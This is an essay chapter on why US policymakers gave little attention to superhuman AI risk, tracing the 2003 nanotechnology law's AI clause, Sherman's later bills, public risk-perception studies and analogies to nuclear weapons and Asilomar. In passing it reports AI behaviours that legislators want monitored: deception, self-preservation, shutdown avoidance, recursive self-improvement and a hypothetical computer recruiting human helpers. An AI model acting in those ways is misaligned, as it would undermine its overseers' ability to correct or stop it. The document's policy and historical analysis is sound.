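### "Which exceeds human capacity"

The bill became Public Law 108-153 on 3 December 2003, under the Senate version's number, S. 189. Section 2 of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) lists eleven activities for a new National Nanotechnology Program. The tenth is to ensure that "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" are considered as the technology develops. Congress included among these concerns the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", a more definite description of Sherman's subject than "nonhuman intelligence".

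The program was to address the concerns by setting up research to identify them, requiring its research centres to work on them, and holding regular public discussions. The Act lists citizens' panels, which Winner had proposed, as one possible form for those discussions.

Section 5 ordered a study. Every three years the National Research Council, the working arm of the national academies, was to evaluate the whole program, and as part of the first evaluation it was to assess whether nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible development. Congress listed six subjects for this study:

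- self-replicating machines or devices at the nanoscale
- the release of such machines into nature
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- the enhancement of human intelligence
- the development of artificial intelligence

Encryption is presumably on the list because of the guideline about encrypting the blueprints of self-copying devices. Someone who helped write the section had evidently read work by people who worried about runaway machines. Peterson had also asked the committee for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and Congress ordered a similar study of whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful materials and devices.

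This was quick for legislation. Sherman raised the subject in April, surprising even a witness from the Foresight Institute, and by December it was in federal law twice. The second mention, in section 5, was weaker. It referred only to "developing artificial intelligence" and left out the words about exceeding human capacity, so a reviewer could address that item by discussing faster chips.

The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeats the assignment from the Act almost word for word. The committee had to evaluate thirteen aspects of the program, including its management, its funding and America's position relative to other countries. It also had to carry out the two special studies, and AI was the last of six examples in one of them. Congress had asked for the review by 10 June 2005, but it came out in 2006, as *A Matter of Size*. Even if every member had shared Yudkowsky's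 fears, the committee could only have recommended guidelines that no one was obliged to adopt.

### What an official had to do

In the Act, Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, but none of it was for the AI clause. An authorisation permits spending, and a separate law has to provide the money.

Congress wrote a stronger instruction elsewhere in the same Act. Section 8 required the Department of Energy to spend $25 million a year on groups of researchers who would combine nanotechnology with biology and medical imaging. At least $10 million of that had to go to one or more of these groups every year, and anyone could check whether it had. This weakens the argument against the 5% rule, since Congress was evidently willing to fix an amount when it wanted something enough.

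The AI clause required only that officials ensure certain concerns "are considered". Suppose that in 2005 an official at the NSF has money for one more grant and must choose between two proposals. A team of biologists wants to find out whether tiny silver particles harm fish, and a philosopher wants to study what might happen if machines came to exceed human capacity. Congress mentioned both environmental concerns and superhuman AI, so either grant would count towards the official's duty. The biologists have tanks, a method and results promised within two years, all of which her reviewers know how to judge, while the philosopher has only an argument. Almost anyone in the official's position would fund the biologists.

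Congress would have had trouble noticing if the program spent nothing on AI. The Act required an annual report on spending, but the report gave a single figure for everything done under the tenth activity. If the program spent a million dollars on silver particles and nothing on AI, the budget would show a million dollars spent on social concerns. The advisory panel had to judge whether the program dealt adequately with such concerns in general, and Congress wanted most of the panel's members to come from universities and industry.

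Colvin had warned the committee that officials would read "societal impact" as a code word for social science, so if members wanted environmental research they would have to ask for it by name. Sherman did get AI named, but the experience of 2001 suggests that this wasn't enough, because the NSF had named social effects in its invitation and funded no work on them.

The clause also applied only to AI made with nanotechnology, so an official could reasonably reply that a program written for ordinary computers was somebody else's responsibility. The agencies' nanotechnology experts mostly knew about materials and chemistry, and had no special reason to understand an intelligence explosion or how to make an AI Friendly.

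An outside group could still have followed up by asking each agency every year what it had done about AI, passing the answers to Sherman, and encouraging a sympathetic professor to apply for a grant. This would have taken patience but little money. But the Singularity Institute, the obvious candidate, still had no executive director when the Act passed.

Sherman's later speeches and proposals are the best evidence of what became of the clause. He continued to cite the hearing but didn't mention a research programme that came out of his amendment, though he would have had every reason to. By the 2020s he was saying that hardly anyone did such research. This evidence is indirect, because an agency could have satisfied the clause with a workshop or a few paragraphs in a report, and he might not have thought either worth mentioning.

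### Sherman's later campaign

Sherman was still talking about the subject four years later. In *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), a speech to a healthcare technology conference published on his website in a version updated in 2013, he called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He had some authority to make the comparison because he had chaired the House subcommittee on nonproliferation. He said that intelligent computers would help people build still more intelligent ones, as Good had argued in 1965. He also expected a malevolent computer to find human helpers who would act for it in return for a good stock tip, though some people thought it could do no harm because it was stuck in a box.

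He also told the audience that the experts at the 2003 hearing had agreed that in roughly 25 years a computer would pass the Turing test and, more importantly, exceed human intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

The transcript doesn't support Sherman's recollection. Kurzweil and Peterson had said close to 25 years, Colvin had said 45, and Winner had refused to give an estimate. Sherman had not mentioned the Turing test in his question or limited it to computers. Kurzweil and Peterson were also well known for predicting rapid technological change, and a panel chosen to discuss nanotechnology could not represent AI researchers. Sherman had predicted that members would forget the answers within a decade. He remembered them better than he had predicted, but he forgot most of the disagreement.

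He found it reassuring that a machine could be intelligent without being "ambitious". He used the word to mean having an instinct to survive and a wish to change the world to make survival more likely. He said his washing machine didn't care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse seemed to. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to develop computers that were as useful as possible but had no self-awareness, or at least no ambition.

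This request was more specific than most activists' had been, but it assumes that engineers can leave ambition out of a machine. Yudkowsky's mannequin objection to Hibbard suggests otherwise, since the machine in it did damage without any instinct to survive. A machine with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being turned off, since it could no longer pursue that goal, so it may behave like the mouse without feeling anything a mouse feels.

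Congressman Brad Sherman eventually wrote a bill of his own. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a document from his office, describes the bill as a response to the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Researchers would study how to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own, and how to prevent these traits. Sherman wants "a few million" dollars for this, and compares it with the trillions America spends on defence against China and Russia. He says that AI companies have no financial interest in doing the work themselves.

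His office exaggerates when it claims that virtually no such research exists, since its next sentence cites findings in *Nature* about models that deceive, cheat and plot murder. But the bill would fix the main defects of the 2003 clause by naming an agency, providing for grants and covering all AI, regardless of how it is built.

Sherman's office consulted Nate Soares while developing the bill. Soares has led MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, who had once hoped to reach the Singularity without politicians interfering. The office calls the book a recent best-seller, so its description of the bill dates from autumn 2025 or later. The description gives no bill number or date of introduction, so the Act may still be a draft.

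In June 2026 Sherman also tried to attach the idea to a bill whose House Rules Committee text was more than a thousand pages long. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed a single sentence declaring a "sense of Congress" that the government should work with the leading AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop self-awareness, ambition and the rest of his list. A sense of Congress is a nonbinding opinion, so he was asking for less than he got in 2003, when Congress told a federal program to act.

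Sherman's second *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the same day, had more substance. It would have widened a definition in the bill to cover AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control. It lists warning signs, including deception, recursive self-improvement, attempts to avoid shutdown and "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy", which means that a system protects itself because doing so helps with some other goal. The amendment, which Sherman may not have drafted himself, went beyond his earlier remarks about the washing machine and the mouse.

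Some of these signs are much easier to check than others. A tester can give an AI a task, let it find out that someone is about to switch it off, and watch whether it interferes. There is no comparable, generally accepted test for self-awareness, and experts would testify on both sides if a court had to decide whether a machine had an "internal model of itself". Shutdown avoidance is therefore a better subject than consciousness for a law that officials can enforce.

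By September 2026, dozens of members of both parties were promoting plans to regulate AI, the Hindustan Times reported in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, though there was little sign that Congress would pass one. The House Science Committee, which had heard Sherman's question in 2003, approved eleven AI bills in July, all from a package by two other members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces into one bill ready for a vote in December.

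## Why did so few people take the risk seriously?

The simplest answer is that hardly anyone had heard of the risk. Hibbard's plan depended on this answer, since he expected public education to create a movement that would get a law passed. This reasoning is an example of the *information-deficit view*, the assumption that people disregard a risk because they lack facts and will change their minds once they have them.

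Nanotechnology offers the period's best test of that view. Few people knew much about it, Congress covered it in the same law as superhuman AI, and researchers measured what happened when people learned more.

### What people knew about nanotechnology

In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University published a nationally representative telephone survey of 1,536 American adults. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 40% predicted that it would bring more benefits than risks, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported. The survey included three true-or-false statements, one of them about whether products on sale already used nanotechnology. People got one right on average, according to *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005), a review of 20 studies. Random guessing would have averaged 1.5, so many people presumably declined to guess.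 In a British survey of 1,005 adults the same year, 29% had heard of nanotechnology and about 19% could define it in some way.

About half of American adults still said in 2008 that they had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech and Synbio* (2008). IEEE Spectrum reported that the share who had "heard a lot" fell from 10% in 2006 to 6% and later to 5%, despite a long series of outreach projects. Different firms ran some of these polls, so a change of one point means little, but the projects clearly hadn't made the subject familiar to most people, who had no reason to look for facts about it.

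Pollsters also noticed that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, and some concluded that the rest would like it too once they learned more. The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues doubted this and ran an online experiment with 1,862 American adults in December 2006 (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and another about risks, such as harmful particles in the air and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

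The researchers had also measured people's cultural outlook with 30 questions. Individualists want people and businesses left free to make their own way, while communitarians put more weight on the needs of the group. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences of rank and authority, which egalitarians want to reduce.

| Group | Average without the two paragraphs | Average with them |
|---|---|---|
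| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information barely changed the overall average because it pushed people with different outlooks in opposite directions. Kahan argued that people who admire commerce dislike warnings about technology because a warning sounds like a reason to restrict business, while people who blame industry for inequality readily believe that industry is also dangerous.

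The experiment also suggested that knowledgeable people liked nanotechnology because enthusiasts for technology are the first to learn about new inventions. Among those who had heard at least something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the knowledgeable group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect".

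The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008. The effect was small, since a shift of 0.16 is about a twentieth of the scale's full range. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. In *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, Kahan and Rejeski (2009) reported that people in a second national experiment again interpreted the arguments according to their outlook. The same team ran that experiment, so a replication by other researchers would be more convincing.

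A later survey led by Cobb suggests that prior knowledge matters as well as values. NC State reported that telling people about risks as well as benefits increased support for nanotechnology among those who had heard of it and slightly reduced support among those who hadn't. The survey was about medicine and human enhancement, so it doesn't directly contradict Kahan.

Hibbard's message might have divided people in the same way. Readers who distrusted corporations would probably have found his warning about their $5 billion computers persuasive, while those who admired business might have dismissed it as an excuse for regulation. This is a guess, because Kahan and his colleagues did not ask about AI. They also measured only what people believed, not whether they would rank the risk above other concerns or act on it.

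Ignorance was a real obstacle, but it cannot explain why the people who did have the information mostly failed to act. Members of the House Science Committee heard Sherman's question in April 2003 and three weeks later refused to set aside any money for research on such questions. The AAAI panel spent months discussing an intelligence explosion and then proposed reassuring the public.

### Nothing to show

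One reason was that the activists had no machine that showed the danger. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross more than 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle got stuck after a little over seven miles. Anyone who watched would have found it hard to worry about machines taking control of the world.

People often fail to prepare even for dangers that are much easier to imagine than smarter-than-human AI. In his other chapter in the Oxford book, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) noted that people on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. A researcher who studied them in 1962 thought that they could not picture floods that had never occurred, and that the floods they had seen recently limited the losses they worried about. If people judged AI in the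 same way, the worst they would have worried about in 2003 was a program crashing.

AI researchers had also made confident predictions that failed, so an official who remembered them had good reason to discount new ones. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

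Yudkowsky himself had once forecast a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2008 he called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers. The admission did him credit, but it also gave sceptics reason to question his other estimates.

The failed forecasts were stronger evidence against the predicted dates than against the danger itself. Simon was wrong to expect a computer chess champion by 1968, but a machine did eventually win, so it would have been a worse mistake to conclude from the delay that one never would.

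### The robot menace

Most people knew of dangerous machines from films and novels, which helped to spread the idea but made it harder to discuss seriously. The House Committee on Science staff, who had reported the view that Joy's essay was science fiction, also credited Crichton's novel *Prey* with bringing Joy's concerns to a wider public. In their paper, they quoted a National Academy of Sciences panel, which said that speculation about nanotechnology, much of it "wildly uninformed", had already captured the public's imagination.

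The association with fiction may have had little effect on ordinary people. Flagg found no evidence that fiction about nanotechnology had influenced public opinion of it by 2005. The association probably did more harm among officials and journalists, who worry more about looking foolish.

Sherman found this out at a later House Science Committee meeting on bills to support science education and research. He said experts gave reason to expect a smarter-than-human supercomputer in about 25 years. He hoped some of the researchers the bills would help train would work on keeping such machines from becoming self-aware and ambitious. The trade publication Inside Higher Ed reported his remarks as news. The political gossip site Wonkette then covered them under the headline "Protecting Your Family From the Robot Menace".

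The Wonkette post *Brad Sherman* called the Science Committee the "goofiest" in Congress. It joked that if Sherman wanted robots to avoid self-awareness, ambition and intelligence, he should get them elected to Congress. The joke mostly mocked Congress. The post repeated Sherman's request accurately and gave no reason to think he was wrong, but readers who had seen enough films about robots did not need a reason to dismiss him.

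Another member of Congress who considered supporting Sherman could see that it meant risking ridicule now to prevent a danger 25 years away. Still, one post on a humour site can't have decided federal policy, and Sherman kept his seat.

Yudkowsky complained that journalists who wrote about AI cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence". A reporter who knows the films are fiction may still remember them as something that happened once and could happen again. A viewer may also expect the usual ending, in which somebody saves the world. Yudkowsky also wrote that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris will discuss human extinction calmly, as if it belonged to myth. He acknowledged that he had no experiment to support this last observation.

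### The people officials listened to

An official who distrusted films could have asked AI researchers, but most said nothing about superhuman machines in public, and some were scornful, like the anonymous researcher in *Wired*'s 2001 profile of Yudkowsky. Specialists can reject an unfamiliar danger too quickly, though it is usually sensible to defer to them. Yudkowsky recounted that when Leo Szilard suggested a nuclear chain reaction might make a weapon possible, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate.

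Kahan's second experiment suggests how the lack of worried experts may have affected the public. He and his colleagues attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional experts with different apparent values. People tended to side with the expert whose values resembled their own, whichever position that expert took. They divided less when they saw experts like themselves on both sides. In 2003 so few recognised experts were on the worried side of the AI debate that hardly anyone, whatever their values, could find one to trust.

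Winner, the political scientist at the 2003 hearing, argued that a technology's promoters speak first and loudest. The hearing gives some support to this. It was supposed to examine nanotechnology's effects on society, but one of the House Committee on Science's prepared questions for Winner was about what influences the "successful adoption" of new technologies, and the committee also asked Peterson about "potential roadblocks".

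Promoters also made claims about public opinion. The Semiconductor Industry Association published a 2004 poll of 400 adults under a headline about respondents wanting the government to make American leadership in nanoscience a priority. That July, Peterson's organisation, the Foresight Institute, welcomed Cobb and Macoubrie's survey. Its article *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) credited Americans with "a remarkably accurate understanding" of the technology's benefits and drawbacks, though most people in the survey could not answer factual questions about nanotechnology.

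Even the researchers who studied public opinion had an interest in nanotechnology's success. Kahan and Rejeski warned that bad communication might discourage private investment and leave the technology politically stalled, like nuclear power. They also wanted appropriate regulation, so their concern about investment doesn't discredit their results, but it shows how widely people assumed that nanotechnology should go ahead.

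### Elections and manners

House members face voters every two years. In 2003, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was thirteen House elections away, and a member who spent money on the problem could expect no visible result before any of them. Boehlert, the committee's chairman, opened the hearing by saying that Congress rarely steps back to think about the consequences of technological change.

Success would have been hard to see even in 2029. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted, the writer Nassim Taleb pointed out that it is easy to add up the cost of preventing a disaster but hard to show that the disaster would otherwise have happened. A legislator who helped to prevent one might therefore have only the cost to show voters.

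Governments can make long-range policy even though politicians serve short terms. The Social Security trustees make projections for 75 years, but the law requires them to, and millions of pensioners notice if the money runs short. There was no comparable group of voters concerned with superhuman AI.

The activists did little to build public support. Some were openly contemptuous of the public on the SL4 mailing list, but few voters read it, so the insults cannot have put off many of them. Most activists addressed people like themselves, which probably did more harm.

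Kahan and colleagues estimated that a strongly individualistic white man with a doctorate had a 63% chance of having heard at least something about nanotechnology, compared with 10% for an African American who was otherwise average. The Extropians came from much the same part of the population as the first group. Such people were easy to interest in superhuman machines, but they tended to be relaxed about technological risks and hostile to regulation. Egalitarians and communitarians might have believed a warning more readily, but the activists seldom tried to reach them.

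### Yudkowsky's catalogue of biases

Yudkowsky's explanation was more general. Psychologists had found that people make predictable mistakes about probability and risk, and he thought several of these would affect how people judge a threat to humanity. The table lists the main ones, with one experiment or survey for each.

| Bias | How it works | Evidence he cited |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. | People thought accidents killed as many people as disease did. Disease killed about 16 times as many. |
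| Hindsight | An event seems more predictable once it has happened. | About 24% of people who knew only what a city had known thought a flood likely enough to require precautions. Of those who knew that it had happened, 57% called the city negligent. |
| Conjunction fallacy | Adding details can make a story seem likelier, although it must become less likely. | After reading a description of Linda, a former student activist, 89% of 88 students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. |
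| Confirmation | People look for evidence that supports their idea and neglect evidence that might refute it. | Only 21% worked out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that the numbers increase. |
| Anchoring | A number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. | A wheel stopped at 15 or 65. People then guessed the percentage of African countries in the UN, with medians of 25 and 45. |
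| Affect | A general good or bad feeling takes the place of a calculation. | On a scale from 0 to 20, support for "saving 150 lives" averaged 10.4. Support for "saving 98% of 150 lives" averaged 13.6. |
| Scope neglect | The size of a problem has little influence on how much people would pay to solve it. | People would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. |
| Overconfidence | People are wrong much more often than they expect. | People gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer. For 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges. About 20 should have. |
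| Bystander apathy | People in a group wait for somebody else to react. | When smoke entered a room, 75% of people who were alone reported it. Only 10% did so when two others, who were secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it. |

Most of these findings have held up reasonably well. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated several anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found larger effects than the original experimenters had. Researchers have also repeatedly found hindsight bias and overconfidence. When they repeat the 2-4-6 experiment, usually only around 20% of participants find the rule. People commit the conjunction fallacy even when they bet real money, though far fewer do so when asked how many women out of a hundred like Linda are bank tellers.

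Other results need more qualification. People's mistakes about causes of death closely matched newspaper coverage, but this doesn't prove that the coverage caused them. Scope neglect is a matter of degree. In another survey Yudkowsky cited, people would pay only about four times as much to remove a risk from drinking water when the risk was 600 times as large. When Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled earlier bystander studies in 2011, they found a weaker effect in emergencies that were plainly dangerous. Superhuman AI was not plainly an emergency in 2003, so the smoke experiment remains a fair comparison. An official unsure whether to worry would have looked at her colleagues and seen that they were calm.

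The list of biases explains less than it seems to. Scope neglect can explain why people did not worry much more about human extinction than about an ordinary disaster, but in 2003 they worried about extinction much less. Availability bias fits better, because people judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody remembers a human extinction.

Some of the biases could also lead people to worry too much. A detailed story about an AI that escapes from a laboratory and builds a factory may seem likelier than the statement that AI is dangerous. Confirmation bias was at least as great a danger on SL4 as in Congress, since SL4's members had chosen to spend their evenings discussing the Singularity. Yudkowsky knew this and warned readers to be "very careful not to have too much fun accusing others of biases". He added that psychology cannot settle a factual question about a technology.

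### The case for doing nothing

Sceptics can reply that people made no mistake in giving the risk little attention. In 2003 nobody had built anything close to a superhuman machine or knew how to. Specialists had repeatedly been too optimistic about progress, and most of them were not worried. A busy official who used this evidence to rank AI below terrorism and disease was reasoning normally.

Hindsight bias strengthens the sceptics' case, because anyone who reads the 2003 hearing today knows how far AI has come since. In the flood experiment, 56% of the people told to avoid hindsight bias still found the city negligent. Yudkowsky made a related point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal. Engineers had seen warning signs, but to be sure of preventing the accident, NASA would have had to deal with every warning that looked equally serious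 at the time. Similarly, if Congress had acted on superhuman AI in 2003, it would also have had to act on grey goo and every other danger that equally respectable people were warning about.

Congress also did roughly what the two main activists had recommended about regulation, since Yudkowsky wanted none and Hibbard wanted none yet.

These arguments are strong against a law but much weaker against paying for research. If Congress had found twenty remote dangers as plausible as superhuman AI and spent $400,000 a year on research into each, the total would have been $8 million a year, about 1% of what the House committee's bill authorised for nanotechnology. Congress could have afforded to fund research into many warnings that turned out to be false.

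Much of the engineering that the money could have paid for would have been of little use later, because the AI programs of 2003 were so unlike the ones that followed. But Hibbard and Yudkowsky had not needed to build anything to identify the problem of a machine that pursues its reward instead of what people want, and a few paid researchers could have continued from there. Even if they had found no solution, officials would have had some independent experts to consult when the machines improved.

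## What do earlier campaigns about dangerous technology show?

People on every side of the early debate about superhuman AI argued from history. The London *Times* compared Joy's essay with Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb. Hibbard wanted to copy the consumer movement, Brown and Duguid cited the resistance to genetically modified food, and Posner discussed the search for dangerous asteroids. The AAAI panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for their own research.

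The table gives dates for these cases and for two others that witnesses raised at the 2003 hearing.

| Case | Early warning | Event that made it visible | First binding measure | Years from warning | Years from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Leo Szilard, 1934 | Hiroshima, 1945 | US atomic energy law, 1946; test ban treaty, 1963 | 12; 29 | 1; 18 |
| Recombinant DNA | Robert Pollack and Paul Berg, 1972 | None | Conditions on US research grants, 1976 | 4 | None to count from |
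| Car safety | American doctors, 1930s | General Motors' spying on Ralph Nader, 1966 | US safety law, 1966 | About 30 | Under 1 |
| Genetically modified crops | Jeremy Rifkin, 1983 | American soya reaches Europe, 1996 | European approval rules, 1990 | 7 | The rules came 6 years earlier |
| Human Genome Project | James Watson, 1988 | None | Legal minimum for ethics research, 1993 | 5 | None to count from |
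| Nanotechnology | Eric Drexler, 1986 | None | Disclosure rule in Berkeley, California, 2006 | 20 | None to count from |
| Asteroids | Luis Alvarez and colleagues, 1980 | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | US search law, 2005 | 25 | 11 |

The first measure came between 4 and about 30 years after the warning, with a median of 12. By this count, 24 years passed between Joy's essay and the EU's AI Act of 2024. These figures depend heavily on where the count starts. Starting with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, which described atomic bombs, would add 20 years to the first row, and a count for AI could start with Good in 1965.

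### Szilard's patent and Einstein's letter

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough lump might release enormous energy. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and asked the authorities to keep it secret. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Szilard hoped the military would notice the idea and pay for research, but it didn't.

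Wellerstein suggested to Grace that a visionary may just be "a crank who later turns out to be correct", and on his blog, Restricted Data, he argued that people had good reason to ignore Szilard. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission yet, so Szilard could not name an element that would behave as he wanted. His main example used carbon and beryllium and relied on neutrons that travelled in pairs, which nobody had observed. He also suggested a reaction that turned one neutron into two, but it would have used more energy than it released. An official in 1934 could not have picked out the correct parts of the patent the way a reader who knows about fission can.

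Szilard's thinking still proved useful. The historian Spencer Weart wrote that only Szilard had concentrated on nuclear energy and secrecy for more than five years. When news of fission arrived in early 1939, Szilard saw almost at once that it might be the reaction he had been looking for, and he set up an experiment to check. This is the most encouraging part of the story for the early AI activists, because Szilard was better prepared than physicists who had waited for evidence, even though he had most of the details wrong.

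Szilard first tried secrecy, asking physicists in several countries not to publish anything about chain reactions. The Americans, British and Danes mostly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published his measurements. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, several governments started weapons programmes as a result. The plan failed because one laboratory wouldn't cooperate, a weakness Yudkowsky later warned about in strategies that need everyone's cooperation.

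Szilard then persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the popular account, that the letter of 2 August 1939 "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". Wellerstein thinks the letter made very little difference. Roosevelt set up a small committee to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible, and by 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the current war. A British committee disagreed and sent a report, which the chairman of the American committee did not pass on. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to it and convinced Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator. Bush took control of the research and pushed it into bomb production in late 1942.

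Grace reached the same conclusion about the letter, but she had interviewed Wellerstein, so their agreement is not independent. The letter did help in one way, by getting Roosevelt to approve money. The Nuclear Museum credits Szilard with then obtaining suitable graphite and uranium and helping to achieve the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

The Einstein letter is a risky model for a warning about AI. Einstein and Szilard feared a German bomb and asked the American government to support nuclear research. A similar letter about superhuman machines might persuade a president to build them before China does.

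Szilard and many colleagues began arguing for restraint in 1945. Some petitioned against using the bomb on Japanese cities. After the war, scientists formed a federation and lobbied Congress against a bill that they thought gave the army too much power. They won civilian control of atomic energy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the new civilian commission went on building bombs. The scientists' larger aim was international control. Bush warned President Truman in September 1945 that a secret race could lead to "a very unhappy world", and the United States proposed a plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

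Sherman told the House Committee on Science in 2003 that less than a decade had separated Einstein's letter from the need for a system to stop nuclear weapons spreading. The need did arise that quickly, but governments did not sign the main treaty until 1968, 29 years after the letter. Szilard was still campaigning in 1962, when he founded the Council for a Livable World (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard*, 2015). Even the successes have not lasted, as the Princeton physicist Alex Glaser showed in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025): the world's stock of nuclear weapons is growing again for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

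The comparison with AI fails mainly because the physics was much easier to check. A physicist in 1939 could learn whether to worry by measuring how many neutrons each fission released. An average below one would have ruled out a chain reaction, and therefore a bomb. AI researchers in 2003 had no comparable number to measure. A bomb also stays where its owner puts it, so governments could control the danger by controlling one another. Yudkowsky feared a machine that even the government that owned it could not control.

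### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, another biologist, worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg was annoyed, but he asked colleagues for their opinions and dropped the experiment.

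*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces what happened next. At a scientific meeting in 1973, Herbert Boyer described methods that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, with lawyers, officials and journalists, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made a version of these rules a condition of its grants.

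Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* quotes Berg calling the rules "remarkably effective". Scientists certainly followed them, but it is harder to say whether the rules protected anyone, because the new organisms turned out to be almost harmless. The rules included using weakened bacteria that scientists believed could not survive outside a laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected. Grace thought the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but could not tell how much. The clearest benefit was that many researchers new to the field, whose habits had been very poor, learned to handle germs properly.

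The scientists had several motives besides public safety. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, spoke on the last night about what might happen to them in court if somebody got hurt. His talk frightened them, and they produced recommendations the next day. Many also wanted to prevent Congress from regulating them, and they succeeded. Berg thought scientists tended to see the risks in other people's experiments more readily than in their own, and he attributed this to self-interest. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

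Grace chose Asilomar to find out whether anyone had succeeded at something as unpromising as preparing for superhuman AI. She compared the two efforts on six features that might make such preparation fail.

| Question | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the danger new? | Partly. Laboratories already handled dangerous germs. | More so. People imagined outcomes such as rule by machines. |
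| Were leading scientists worried? | Many were, and they led the effort. | Opinion was mixed, and AI researchers rarely led. |
| Was the risk hard to assess? | Yes | Yes |
| Were the precautions useful for anything else? | Mostly not, apart from better laboratory safety. | Some were. |
| Could people learn safely from mistakes? | Only to a limited extent. | Only to a limited extent. |
| Was the danger at least 15 years away? | No. The experiments were already on the schedule. | Mostly yes. |

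The last row matters most for the activists of 2003. David Baltimore, who helped organise Asilomar, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off. They also deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will act on an uncertain danger, but not that they will act on a distant one.

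Even so, people still use the meeting as a model. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents the choice about AI as the same one that biologists faced. For the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Michigan Public (2025) quoted a description of it as a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the rules, remembered the conference as exciting and confusing.

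### A car law before a consumer movement

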